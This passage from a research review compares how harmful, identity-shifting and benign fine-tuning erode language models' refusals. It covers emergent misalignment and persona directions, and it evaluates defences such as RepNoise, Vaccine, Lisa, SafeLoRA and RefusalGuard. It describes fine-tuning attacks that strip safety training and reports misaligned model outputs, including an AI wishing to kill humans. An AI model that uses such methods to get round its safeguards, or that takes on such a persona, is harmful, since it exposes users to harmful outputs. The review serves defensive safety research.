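The most relevant internal measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on real human data, including good and bad maths answers and secure and vulnerable code. Within 5 to 10 steps, some of these models began to give misaligned answers, but the answers were also increasingly garbled. Once models that were too incoherent were excluded, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was barely active after training on either the good or the bad human data, so it doesn't respond to every kind of faulty answer.

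By contrast, fine-tuning the GPT-4o without safety training on some benign human datasets raised its misalignment score to as much as three times its original level, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was of kinds it had shown before. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be linked to how benign fine-tuning erodes refusals. If they are right, benign training makes an existing weakness worse, while bad advice gives the model a new character. They didn't investigate the link, and the result may be specific to this unusual model.

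One measurement separates harmful from benign training without relying on a particular bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) asked models from four families to answer questionnaires while playing various people. Their answers became more all-or-nothing after harmful training than after benign training. In Qwen3-235B, the internal states for different characters also varied along fewer dimensions in the misaligned model than in the original or the benign control. Harmful data may therefore damage a model's ability to tell characters apart, as well as push it towards a bad one.

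### Is emergent misalignment only erosion?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that training these models on insecure code erodes their alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return, rather than giving them a new character. If so, emergent misalignment would be another case of the reversion that some researchers see in benign fine-tuning.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model fine-tuned on insecure code. He gave all three a malicious answer in which the AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base and insecure-code models assigned its words similar probabilities, both much higher than the aligned model's. For his main internal test, he defined an alignment direction at each layer by subtracting the base model's average internal state from the aligned model's, over the first 64 tokens of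 insecure-code answers. The insecure-code model's position along this direction was close to the aligned model's in the early layers but moved towards the base model's in the deeper layers.

He also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the same code when the user asks for it for educational reasons. They were often at right angles or pointed in opposite directions, which he takes as a sign that training on the insecure code without that reason works against alignment. But he subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them, which can make similar gradients look opposed. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they point almost the same way. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. If he subtracted the average of both datasets together, his figures show that the two kinds of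 example differ, but not that they would train the model in opposite directions.

A more important gap in the test along the alignment direction is that it includes no model trained on good data. If secure code moves a model towards its base version just as far, that movement can't be what makes a model malicious.

### A test of both readings on the same models

Drake and Eberstadt ran this control in July 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-32B models on secure or insecure code, either with LoRA or by changing every weight. They then measured each model's internal change Δ along an alignment direction much like Giordani's and along a persona direction, the difference between average states on misaligned and aligned responses. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so a model could move along one without moving along the other. The table gives the results for the models that started from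 the aligned version.

| Training | Cosine of Δ with the alignment direction | Cosine of Δ with the persona direction | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 | 3.41% |
| Secure code, LoRA | −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 | near 0% |
| Insecure code, all weights | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.34% |
| Secure code, all weights | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.05 | near 0% |

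All four models moved back towards the base model to about the same extent, but only the one that also moved towards the persona became noticeably misaligned. Giordani was therefore right that insecure code pushes a model back towards its base version. However, ordinary code does the same, and this shift alone doesn't make the model malicious.

Base models give further evidence against the erosion reading, since they have no alignment training to lose. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, 21.25% of its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.88% after good medical advice. The rates for the aligned version were nearly the same, at 22.12% and 1.00%. OpenAI's GPT-4o without safety training provides similar evidence. The bad data must have added something in both cases. The base model may still have learned some good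 behaviour from pretraining, which can now include text written by aligned models, so erosion in a looser sense remains possible.

But the persona direction accounts for very little of the overall change. A cosine of 0.11 puts only about 1% of the change's squared length along it, while a cosine of −0.75 puts 56% along the alignment direction. Part of that large shared movement may come from the training format. Drake and Eberstadt used plain text without the usual chat markers, which could by itself make an aligned model's states look more like a base model's. They also didn't report refusal rates, so it isn't known whether the four models lost their refusals equally. If the models did, the shared movement would be a good candidate for what benign and adversarial erosion have in common.

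To test whether the persona direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt added it to another model that shared only the same pretraining. This raised misalignment to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. The direction therefore contributes to misalignment, but its effect in the other model was small, and nearly half of the medical model's misalignment remained without it.

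### The same bad data, with and without the persona

Whether insecure code activates the persona also depends on how the model is trained. With LoRA, misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and training all the weights brought it close to zero. Drake and Eberstadt think a low-rank LoRA update is too small to encode insecure coding as a separate skill, so the model adopts a bad character it can already play. With a higher rank or full fine-tuning, it can learn the narrow skill without the character.

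Full fine-tuning can still misalign a model. It produced the 22% misalignment when the training data was bad medical advice, and it misaligned GPT-4o when Wang and colleagues trained the model on insecure code. The LoRA effect also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

Pushing a model away from the persona can also backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training the 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, its final misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Random pushes left it at or below the original level. They suggest that training strengthened the persona to compensate for the push, and that the stronger persona remained when the push stopped.

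Different kinds of bad data also produce different persona directions. After correcting for directions along which all internal states vary a lot, the cosine between the persona directions from insecure code and bad medical advice was only 0.27. For other pairs, such as financial and sports advice, it was between 0.03 and 0.12. A detector that works for one kind of bad data could therefore easily miss another.

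### Do persona features separate adversarial from benign erosion?

Persona measurements distinguish bad answers from good ones fairly well, at least for the synthetic advice and code that researchers have used most. Researchers can't yet use them to tell adversarial from benign erosion of safety, because they have mostly studied persona and refusals in different models. The table lists the closest measurements.

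| Training data | Misbehaviour without harmful requests | Persona features or directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | At most 0.46% with sensible sports advice (Nghiem and colleagues) | Toxic persona barely active in GPT-4o (Wang and colleagues); no movement towards the persona with secure code (Drake and Eberstadt) |
| Wrong or harmful answers to ordinary requests | 7.4% to 26.4% with dangerous sports advice (Nghiem and colleagues) | Toxic persona strongly active (Wang and colleagues); depends on training method for insecure code (Drake and Eberstadt) |
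| Compliance with harmful requests | Rare in Betley and colleagues' models; above 6% in Mistral-7B (Nghiem and colleagues) | No separate measurement |
| Identity-shifting dialogues | No measurement | No measurement |

None of these studies measured persona features in a model that had demonstrably lost many of its refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Low persona feature activation might therefore mean that benign erosion works differently from adversarial erosion, or only that safety hadn't eroded much in these models.

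Behavioural evidence makes it doubtful that harmful fine-tuning removes refusals by giving the model a malicious persona, since models can lose most of their refusals and remain civil. A milder persona that obeys everybody could still be involved, but the toxic persona feature wouldn't necessarily detect it.

The most surprising omission is identity-shifting data, the only kind that explicitly gives the model a new character. The toxic persona feature responds to jailbreak prompts that assign a character. Yet the character assigned by identity-shifting data is obedient, not cruel, and Leong and colleagues found that this training left Llama-2's internal refusal signal almost unchanged. Applying the same persona detector to copies of one model fine-tuned on benign, harmful and identity-shifting data, at equal attack success rates, would show whether obedience and malice are separate changes.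 If the toxic persona were active only in the copy trained on harmful data, it would be tracking harmful answers. If it were active in both adversarial copies but not in the benign one, it would be the first internal measurement to separate the three copies by the trainer's intent.

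## Do defences against harmful training also stop benign erosion?

Researchers have designed many defences against harmful fine-tuning and tested some of them on benign data too. If a defence prevents both kinds of damage, harmful and benign training may erode safety by the same mechanism, but if it prevents only one, the mechanisms probably differ in some way.

The first of these inferences is weak because a defence that limits all change to the model will stop both kinds of erosion. A learning rate of zero, for example, would prevent all erosion without showing how it happens. In a less extreme example from *Panacea* (2025), a model was trained on data that was 10% harmful. Adding random noise to its weights then raised its loss on harmful answers, even though random noise contains no information about safety. The noise also degraded the model's general performance. A defence is therefore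 informative about the mechanism only if it blocks something specific and the model still learns its new task.

A defence that withstands harmful data but fails on ordinary data can be more informative than one that withstands both, because it should easily withstand ordinary data if benign erosion is just a milder form of harmful erosion. But the defence may also fail because ordinary data looks unlike the data it was built for, and that has to be ruled out first.

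The results are easier to compare as a share of the damage:

share prevented = 1 − (rise in harmfulness with the defence) / (rise without it)

A value of 1 means full protection, 0 means none, and a negative value means that the defence made things worse.

### RepNoise and the data it was built for

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed a defence called RepNoise for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer has no control over later training, so all the protection has to be in the weights before release. RepNoise trains the aligned model further on this loss:

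L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. L_noise measures how far the model's internal states on harmful answers are from random noise, so reducing it scrambles those states. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and training increases it because of the minus sign. This training is meant to make an attacker rebuild the representations behind harmful answers instead of just uncovering them.

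RepNoise worked well on the data it was designed for. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 harmful examples from the BeaverTails dataset raised its average score on a harmfulness classifier from 0.05 to 0.73 (out of 1). With RepNoise, the score rose only to 0.12, so the defence prevented about 90% of the increase.

Rosati and colleagues also repeated two of the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, using different RepNoise settings. GPT-4 graded harmfulness on the usual five-point scale.

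| Training data | Without RepNoise | With RepNoise | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 | 25% |
| Alpaca (about 52,000 examples) | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 | −47% |

The figures don't support the conclusion that RepNoise defends against both Alpaca and identity-shifting training. The defended model became more harmful than the undefended one after training on Alpaca, and its score of 3.4 after identity-shifting training is still a serious failure.

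RepNoise's failure on Alpaca may only show that it protects against data similar to its own, so the failure is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that benign erosion is a milder form of harmful erosion. RepNoise also fails on unfamiliar *harmful* data. A model that Rosati and colleagues had defended with BeaverTails examples scored 0.06 after training on 100 harmful examples from BeaverTails, but 0.74 after training on 100 built from HEx-PHI requests. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered the second score to 0.01. Alpaca is much less like BeaverTails than HEx-PHI is, so the same limitation may explain the failure on Alpaca.

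The difference of 0.45 points on one benign dataset is weak evidence and may also be partly luck, because RepNoise is very sensitive to random seeds. One version withstood three passes of an attack that defeated another version in a single pass.

The failure on Alpaca may be more than that. When Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten or so layers while applying RepNoise, nearly all the protection disappeared, whereas freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. RepNoise therefore depends on changes early in the network, but Guo and colleagues argue that benign training does its damage near the output. If they are right, the defence may be in the wrong place. However, pruning the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers kept Llama-3.1 almost harmless after training on Dolly, as described earlier. RepNoise has a similar aim, so perhaps it removed too little.

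A further experiment in *Representation Noising* suggests that harmless training can make later harmful training more damaging. Rosati and colleagues trained the undefended Llama-2 on five harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured records. None of these tasks made the model more harmful. But after further training on 1,000 harmful examples, its harmfulness score rose to between 0.55 and 0.75, compared with 0.47 without the harmless training. The RepNoise model mostly resisted the harmful training, but after one of the harmless tasks its score reached 0.27 instead of 0.08.

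Benign training can weaken a model's safety without visibly changing its answers. We would expect this if benign and harmful training moved the model in partly the same direction. Another possible explanation is that a model that has just adapted to one new task adapts more quickly to anything else. Measuring how fast the model learns other harmless data after training on the harmless tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

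### Vaccine and the weakness of early protection

Vaccine, another defence from 2024, changes the original safety training. Its starting point, according to *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025), is that harmful examples cause a drift in the model's embeddings, the internal states it computes for a piece of text. Vaccine simulates such a drift while the model learns to refuse:

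min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_safety(θ, ε)

Here ε is a disturbance added to the internal states and ρ is its maximum size. The inner step finds the disturbance that most weakens refusals, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway. The formula doesn't depend on what causes the disturbance, so Vaccine ought to help against benign training if that also disturbs the internal states.

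In practice, the defence did little against either harmful or benign fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues found that it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.47 to 0.28 in their weakest attack, which used 1,000 harmful examples, but only from 0.74 to 0.73 with 10,000. It also barely reduced the safety erosion from fine-tuning on a benign database task. Because it largely failed in both cases, these results can't show whether the mechanism is the same.

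*Panacea* reports that defences that act before fine-tuning give way after enough training steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that covers both benign and adversarial changes to a model, found that current defences of this kind largely fail under systematic stress tests. According to *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), among the published defences with publicly available models, only RepNoise and TAR offered any resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

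### Lisa, Antidote and a benign database task

Defences can also act during fine-tuning or after it. Lisa mixes safety data into the fine-tuning, so the model keeps training on refusals as it learns the customer's task. After fine-tuning, Antidote uses calibration examples to find the weights most responsible for harmful output and prunes them.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues compared these and other defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat after benign training on SQL Create Context. BackdoorAlign attaches a hidden trigger to safety examples, and DirectionAlign resets some of the fine-tuned weights to their aligned values. STAR-DSS uses a safety signal to adjust training token by token.

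| Defence | When it acts | ASR | Score on the database task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 99.4 |
| Vaccine | before | 14.6% | 99.4 |
| Lisa | during | 12.0% | 94.3 |
| Antidote | after | 10.8% | 92.5 |
| BackdoorAlign | during | 6.9% | 91.5 |
| Constraint on the first tokens | during | 3.3% | 98.5 |
| DirectionAlign | after | 2.1% | 96.8 |
| STAR-DSS | during | 0.0% | 99.0 |
| One refusal example | after | 0.0% | 99.4 |

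The aligned model had an attack success rate of zero, so Vaccine prevented 5% of the damage, Lisa 22% and Antidote 30%. On a test of 330 requests, that is roughly 3, 11 and 15 fewer harmful responses, respectively. Lisa and Antidote also lowered the model's score on its new task by 5 to 7 points.

On the same model and task, Qi and colleagues had reduced the attack success rate to 3.3% with warm-up alone, a small change to the training schedule. Three defences designed for harmful fine-tuning therefore did worse here than warm-up, which is useless against harmful fine-tuning.

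This suggests that the defences target something that matters less in benign erosion, but the table isn't a fair test of that. Zhang and colleagues didn't include the same comparison after harmful training, so we can't tell whether Lisa and Antidote would have done better there. It is also odd that Lisa, which trains on safety data throughout, left ASR at 12.0% when a single refusal afterwards brought it to zero. Researchers may tune competing methods less carefully than their own, and a better-tuned Lisa might have closed most of the gap.

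### Restricting the update

Some defences contain no safety data and only restrict how training can change the weights. Guo and colleagues tested two of these on benign data. One was LoRA, and the other was a form of sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights where the training loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

This method has the same structure as Vaccine, but it disturbs the weights, and does so during the later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues expected it to avoid the sharp changes near the output that they think cause benign erosion.

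| Model and method | ASR after 100 Alpaca examples | ASR after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sharpness-aware | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sharpness-aware | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% |

LoRA prevented the early damage in both models, but it had lost much of its protective effect in Llama by 5,000 examples. Sharpness-aware training helped Qwen at first but barely helped Llama. Guo and colleagues interpret these results as a sudden disruption near the output, which both methods can reduce, followed by a slower accumulation of changes, which neither can stop.

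A simpler explanation for the 2.4% is that LoRA had barely changed the model after 100 examples. With batches of 32 and five passes through the data, that run lasted about 20 steps, while the longer one lasted nearly 800. Guo and colleagues don't report how well the LoRA models had learned to answer in Alpaca's style, so this explanation remains possible. The protection also depended on the starting model. In the Llama version with 256 extra refusals, ASR reached 24.5% after LoRA training on the same 100 examples.

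LoRA gives no such protection against harmful data. In *RefusalGuard*, ten harmful examples removed most of the same Llama model's refusals even with LoRA, though the test and training settings differed. Like warm-up, restricting the update seems to reduce the side effects of training but not the behaviour the examples directly teach.

SafeLoRA makes the restriction more specific by using the difference in weights between a model's base and aligned versions to define a safety subspace. After LoRA training, it compares each layer's update with its projection onto that subspace, and uses the projection instead if the two differ too much. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on four models and four benign tasks with checkable answers.

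When they chose the most accurate version of each, SafeLoRA's model was less harmful in 11 of the 16 cases, once by only 0.02 percentage points, and more harmful in the other five. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, SafeLoRA lowered the rate of harmful responses from 6.93% to 3.18% and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. For Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, it raised the rate from 5.71% to 9.74% and also reduced accuracy. These mixed results are unsurprising if Ponkshe and colleagues are right that the main directions of alignment matter for learning in general, not just for safety.

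The largest but most doubtful apparent success was with Qwen3-4B trained on multiple-choice science questions, where SafeLoRA cut the rate of answers judged unsafe from 48.74% to 5.75%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on this task often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that the judge, Llama Guard 3, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. SafeLoRA may therefore have restored the model's ability to write sentences more than its safety. They don't present the study as a full comparison of defences, and because they tested only benign data, it can't show whether SafeLoRA's protection transfers between harmful and benign training.

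### One defence, both kinds of data

*RefusalGuard* comes closest to a direct test. It freezes the model and trains small edits to its internal states, with a penalty on the part of each edit that lies along the aligned model's refusal directions:

L = L_task + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is an internal state before the edit, h′ is the same state afterwards, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. Training can still change the state along other directions to learn the task. The table compares the method with ordinary LoRA on AdvBench, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of responses with the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating.

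| Training data | ASR, LoRA → RefusalGuard | Rated most harmful, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 70.5% → 0.85% | 67% → 21% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 36.0% → 3.5% | 42% → 24% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 35.0% → 4.0% | 42% → 24% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0% → 4.8% | 44% → 26% |

The defence stopped nearly all the damage from both harmful and benign data, as measured by attack success rate (ASR). Models trained on benign data still learned their tasks, with accuracy only 1.7 to 2.3 points below LoRA's. The penalty covers only a few directions rather than limiting change in general, so this is better evidence than most that harmful and benign training both erode safety through the refusal directions.

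The harmfulness ratings are less encouraging. The defence removed about two thirds of the most harmful responses after harmful training but only about two fifths after benign training. ASR here counts every response that isn't a refusal. By that measure, more than 99% of responses after harmful training were refusals, yet 21% had one of the highest harmfulness ratings. Either many responses refused and then gave harmful content, or one of the two measures is unreliable.

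Part of the protection may also come from editing internal states instead of weights, regardless of the penalty. For harmful data, this can't be the whole explanation, because in the runs that tracked the refusal directions, a moderate penalty removed most of the rise in ASR and a stronger one (λ = 0.5) removed all of it. No matching runs exist for benign data, so we don't know how much the refusal directions themselves matter there.

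Other recent defences work on several kinds of data but reveal less about the mechanism. *GradShield* (2026) outperformed competing defences on both openly harmful and identity-shifting data, each mixed with SAMSum. Without a defence, the identity-shifting mixture was more damaging, with an ASR of 75% compared with 16% for one of the harmful sets. But both kinds of data are adversarial, so this doesn't compare adversarial with benign training. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) tested its method on customer data that ranged from entirely clean to half harmful, but the method includes safety data in the fine-tuning, and training on new refusals can repair a model whatever caused the damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats both kinds of erosion as catastrophic forgetting and applies methods from continual learning, which try to preserve old skills while a model learns new ones.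 These methods would protect refusals along with everything else, so their success wouldn't be evidence of a shared mechanism.

Defences outside the model give the least evidence about whether benign and harmful training erode safety by the same mechanism. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network that reads a fine-tuned model's internal states and routes requests it classifies as harmful to a refusal. In models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, this cut harmful response rates from 19–31% to below 1%, and average task accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. This confirms that the internal states of benignly trained models still contain detectable signs that a request is harmful. Probes find such signs after harmful training too, so a similar network would probably work there, even if the two kinds of training had broken refusal in completely different ways.

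### Which protection transfers

Defences against harmful training work best against benign erosion when they act on refusal itself, either by retraining the model to refuse or by keeping its internal refusal directions fixed. They work poorly when they act on something that precedes refusal, such as the representations behind harmful answers or the speed of early training.

Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 experiments still show the clearest contrast: only warm-up helped against the benign SAMSum data, and only the constraint on the first few tokens helped against harmful data. A difference in severity can't easily explain both results, because the constraint should have stopped a milder form of the same damage more easily.

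These results suggest that harmful and benign training weaken refusal through different processes that both end up affecting the refusal directions. *RefusalGuard* is the main evidence that both affect these directions, but its benign results lack the control needed to make them convincing.

A defence called Security Vectors could test this more directly. The developer trains a LoRA adapter on harmful answers, freezes it, leaves it switched on while the model trains on the attacker's data, and then removes it. With the adapter on, the model already predicts harmful answers well, so it has little left to learn from them. In Rosati and colleagues' weakest attack, this kept the harmfulness score at 0.07, compared with 0.47 without the defence, but it failed against stronger attacks. If benign training also pulls a model in the harmful direction, the same adapter should reduce the erosion caused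 by training on Alpaca or SAMSum, and a random adapter of the same size should not.

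## Could the differences come from how the experiments are set up?

Some of the apparent differences between benign and adversarial training may come from the settings researchers chose for each. A small change to the training schedule, such as warm-up, can determine whether Llama-2 still refuses harmful requests after benign training. Most comparisons changed something besides the kind of data. The 2023 experiments, for instance, compared training on at most 100 harmful examples with training on about 50,000 from Alpaca.

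### Learning rate and batch size

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety erosion that other researchers blame on benign data. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the batch size (how many examples each step averages over) and the number of passes through the data. They gave slower settings more passes so the model could still learn its task. The table compares their default settings, which followed the 2023 experiments, with the best ones they found for Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary conversations out of 10.

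| Training data | ASR, default → tuned | Mean harmfulness (1 to 5) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% → 4.62% | 1.59 → 1.34 | 4.46 → 4.89 |
| Alpaca | 18.46% → 8.08% | 1.63 → 1.34 | 4.98 → 4.67 |
| Identity-shifting | 45.77% → 0.0% | 3.21 → 1.02 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

Better settings cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than half in every row, with little or no loss in conversation quality. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that the aligned model sits in a safe region, or "safety basin", and that large, noisy training steps can push it out. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level where the model's usefulness was still declining slowly. Random noise is unrelated to harmful data, so this result supports the view that benign training can break refusals without pulling the model in a harmful direction.

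The paper's own remedy, a running average of the weights, lowered ASR on Dolly further, to 2.70%. It isn't clear why this works, because with the best setting the original model's share of the average falls to a quarter of its previous value at every step, leaving less than a millionth after ten steps.

The identity-shifting result is harder to interpret than the other two because its dataset had only ten examples, and a gentler run may not have taught the model its new identity. MT-Bench wouldn't detect this, because it doesn't test for obedience. The tuning also helped much less against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the tuned Dolly model still gave harmful answers 48.85% of the time, compared with 57.50% for the default one.

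Kim and colleagues didn't train on openly harmful data, so they can't show that good settings protect only against benign erosion. Settings affect harmful training too. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that harmful training with LoRA at a low learning rate preserved more of the model's reasoning ability but made it less harmful. A rate ten times higher made the attack more successful but sharply reduced general performance. A researcher who uses a low learning rate on Alpaca and a high one on harmful data could therefore find a large difference even if the mechanism were the same.

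Settings don't explain all the differences, however. With Kim and colleagues' default settings, fine-tuning Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, left its ASR at 0.0%, while using a similar number from Dolly raised the ASR to 15.96%.

### Steps and trainable weights

The number of training passes can change how safe a benignly fine-tuned model looks. At the lower of two learning rates, Kim and colleagues saw ASR fall from 15.56% to 8.56% with more passes over Dolly, but at the higher rate it stayed high. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar pattern with LoRA on five benign datasets. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and then fell, and by the fifth pass their two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether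 fine-tuning erodes safety if one stops after one pass and the other after five.

Experiments that compare LoRA with full fine-tuning often change other settings too. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, LoRA seemed to protect Llama-3.1's safety during fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, but the LoRA run also used four times the learning rate of the full fine-tuning run and a batch size of 32 instead of 20.

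In another experiment, LoRA gave no protection. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained small models to imitate another model's responses, to try to make them resist jailbreaks. On Gemma-2-2B, the jailbreak success rate instead rose from 5.0% to 21.6% with LoRA and to 19.8% with full training.

The same confound affects the patching results, because Guo and colleagues trained all the weights and Lee and colleagues used LoRA.

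### Model family and language

The same harmless data can make one model less safe and another apparently safer. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless examples in the style of Dolly and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small models with LoRA, using three random seeds for each language, and tested the models on 440 harmful requests.

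The table shows how often three of the models complied with the requests in English. "Weak" and "strong" mean that LoRA's added matrices were multiplied by 2 and 8, respectively.

| Model | Before | English data, weak | English data, strong | Hindi data, weak | Hindi data, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
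| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% | 36.5% |

Researchers who tested only Gemma would conclude that benign training is very damaging to safety, while those who tested only Qwen would conclude that it improves safety. The improvement in Qwen is probably not real, because the model also complied less with harmless requests, which suggests that it was getting worse in general.

The language of the test can also reverse the conclusion. After training in languages other than English, Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, but the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. Translation errors could explain part of such effects, though not obviously the Portuguese result, because native speakers judged only 1% of a sample of the Portuguese training data inaccurate, compared with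 17% of the Irish.

Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far training moved the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In five of the six models, training on English data moved it furthest, yet the models trained on that data often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. Small shifts accompanied more compliance in the Llama models but more refusals in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The size of an internal shift is a poor measure of damage, so we learn very little by comparing the shift from benign data in one model family with the shift from harmful data in another.

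### Prompt format and judge

Researchers often give each kind of training data its own system prompt. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang et al.) paired its harmful examples with a prompt telling the model always to execute users' instructions, and its GSM8K examples with a plain prompt. Any difference between the resulting models could come from the answers or from the prompt. A useful control would be to train the model on harmless answers with the prompt from the harmful data. This is harder to do for identity-shifting data, because the prompt helps give the model its new identity.

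The judge can also affect results for the two kinds of training unequally. Models trained on harmful answers tend to produce full, fluent ones, while some benign tasks teach the model to answer in a word or a letter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' judge marked one-letter answers as unsafe, which helped raise Qwen3-4B's measured harmfulness from 27.01% to 48.74%. Measured safety also depends on the choice of requests. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

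Even two measures of the same responses can differ a lot. Kim and colleagues' tuned settings cut the ASR on Dolly by 71%, as measured by a search for refusal phrases. On the five-point harmfulness scale, where 1 is safest, the same settings cut the part of the score above 1 by only 43%.

### When benign training damages more than safety

Some "benign" erosion of safety is part of a wider loss of ability. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples, the model lost most of its refusals and nearly a third of its margin over guessing on the MMLU exam. The table compares this run with others on benign data.

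| Model and benign training | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 Alpaca examples, all weights (Guo and colleagues) | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.64% → 55.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 Alpaca examples, all weights (Guo and colleagues) | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.25% → 69.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with 256 extra refusals, 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA (Guo and colleagues) | 0% → 58.8% | 66.47% → 64.53% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, database queries (Zhang and colleagues) | 0% → 15.4% | 45.81% → 45.78% |
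| GPT-4.1, database queries (Zhang and colleagues) | 0% → 12.4% | 86.45% → 86.40% |

The database task eroded safety far less than Alpaca did in Guo and colleagues' runs, and it left general knowledge intact. But in the Llama-3.1 run with full training, refusals may have failed partly because training disrupted the whole network. Internal changes in a model disrupted this way might not be specific to safety.

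Safety can erode severely without general damage to the model, though. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama version with 256 extra refusals answered most harmful requests but lost less than two points on MMLU. It would have been a much better model for studying what benign training does to refusals than the version whose internals Guo and colleagues examined, which had lost 16 points.

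*Token Buncher* shows that aggressive harmful training also reduces general ability, so experiments that compare benign and harmful training need to measure general ability in both models. If only one model is broadly damaged, the internal differences between them may come from that damage instead of the kind of data used in training.

### Degree or kind?

Benign fine-tuning usually removes only some of a model's refusals, while harmful fine-tuning removes nearly all of them. This difference in degree alone can make a single mechanism look like two. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is scored from 0 to 10, with harmful requests spread evenly across that range, and any fine-tuning lowers every score by the same amount. The model complies when the score falls below zero. Benign fine-tuning subtracts 2, so the model complies with 20% of requests, and harmful fine-tuning subtracts 10, so it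 complies with all of them. If a refusal prefix then adds 3 to every score, the benignly trained model refuses every request, while the harmfully trained one still complies with 70%.

Benign and harmful training could differ only in how much they erode safety, yet a researcher might conclude that benign training suppresses refusals while harmful training removes them. In that case, stopping the harmful run once it had eroded safety as much as the benign run would make the apparent difference disappear. If a difference remained between models with the same attack success rate (ASR), the amount of erosion would be a much less likely explanation.

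The same simple model can be tested against Kazdan and colleagues' results for Llama-3, where the attack success rate without a prefix was 47% after ordinary training, 73% after identity-shifting training and 96% after harmful training. Adding the prefix lowered the ordinary model's rate to 7.6%, a drop of about 39 percentage points. If the three models differed only in the amount of erosion, the prefix should have lowered the other two rates by the same amount, to about 34% for the identity-shifted model and 57% for the harmfully trained one. The actual rates were 5% and 78%. The exact predictions assume that refusal tendencies are evenly spread, but under any version of this account, the identity-shifted model would still be more harmful than the ordinary one with the prefix.

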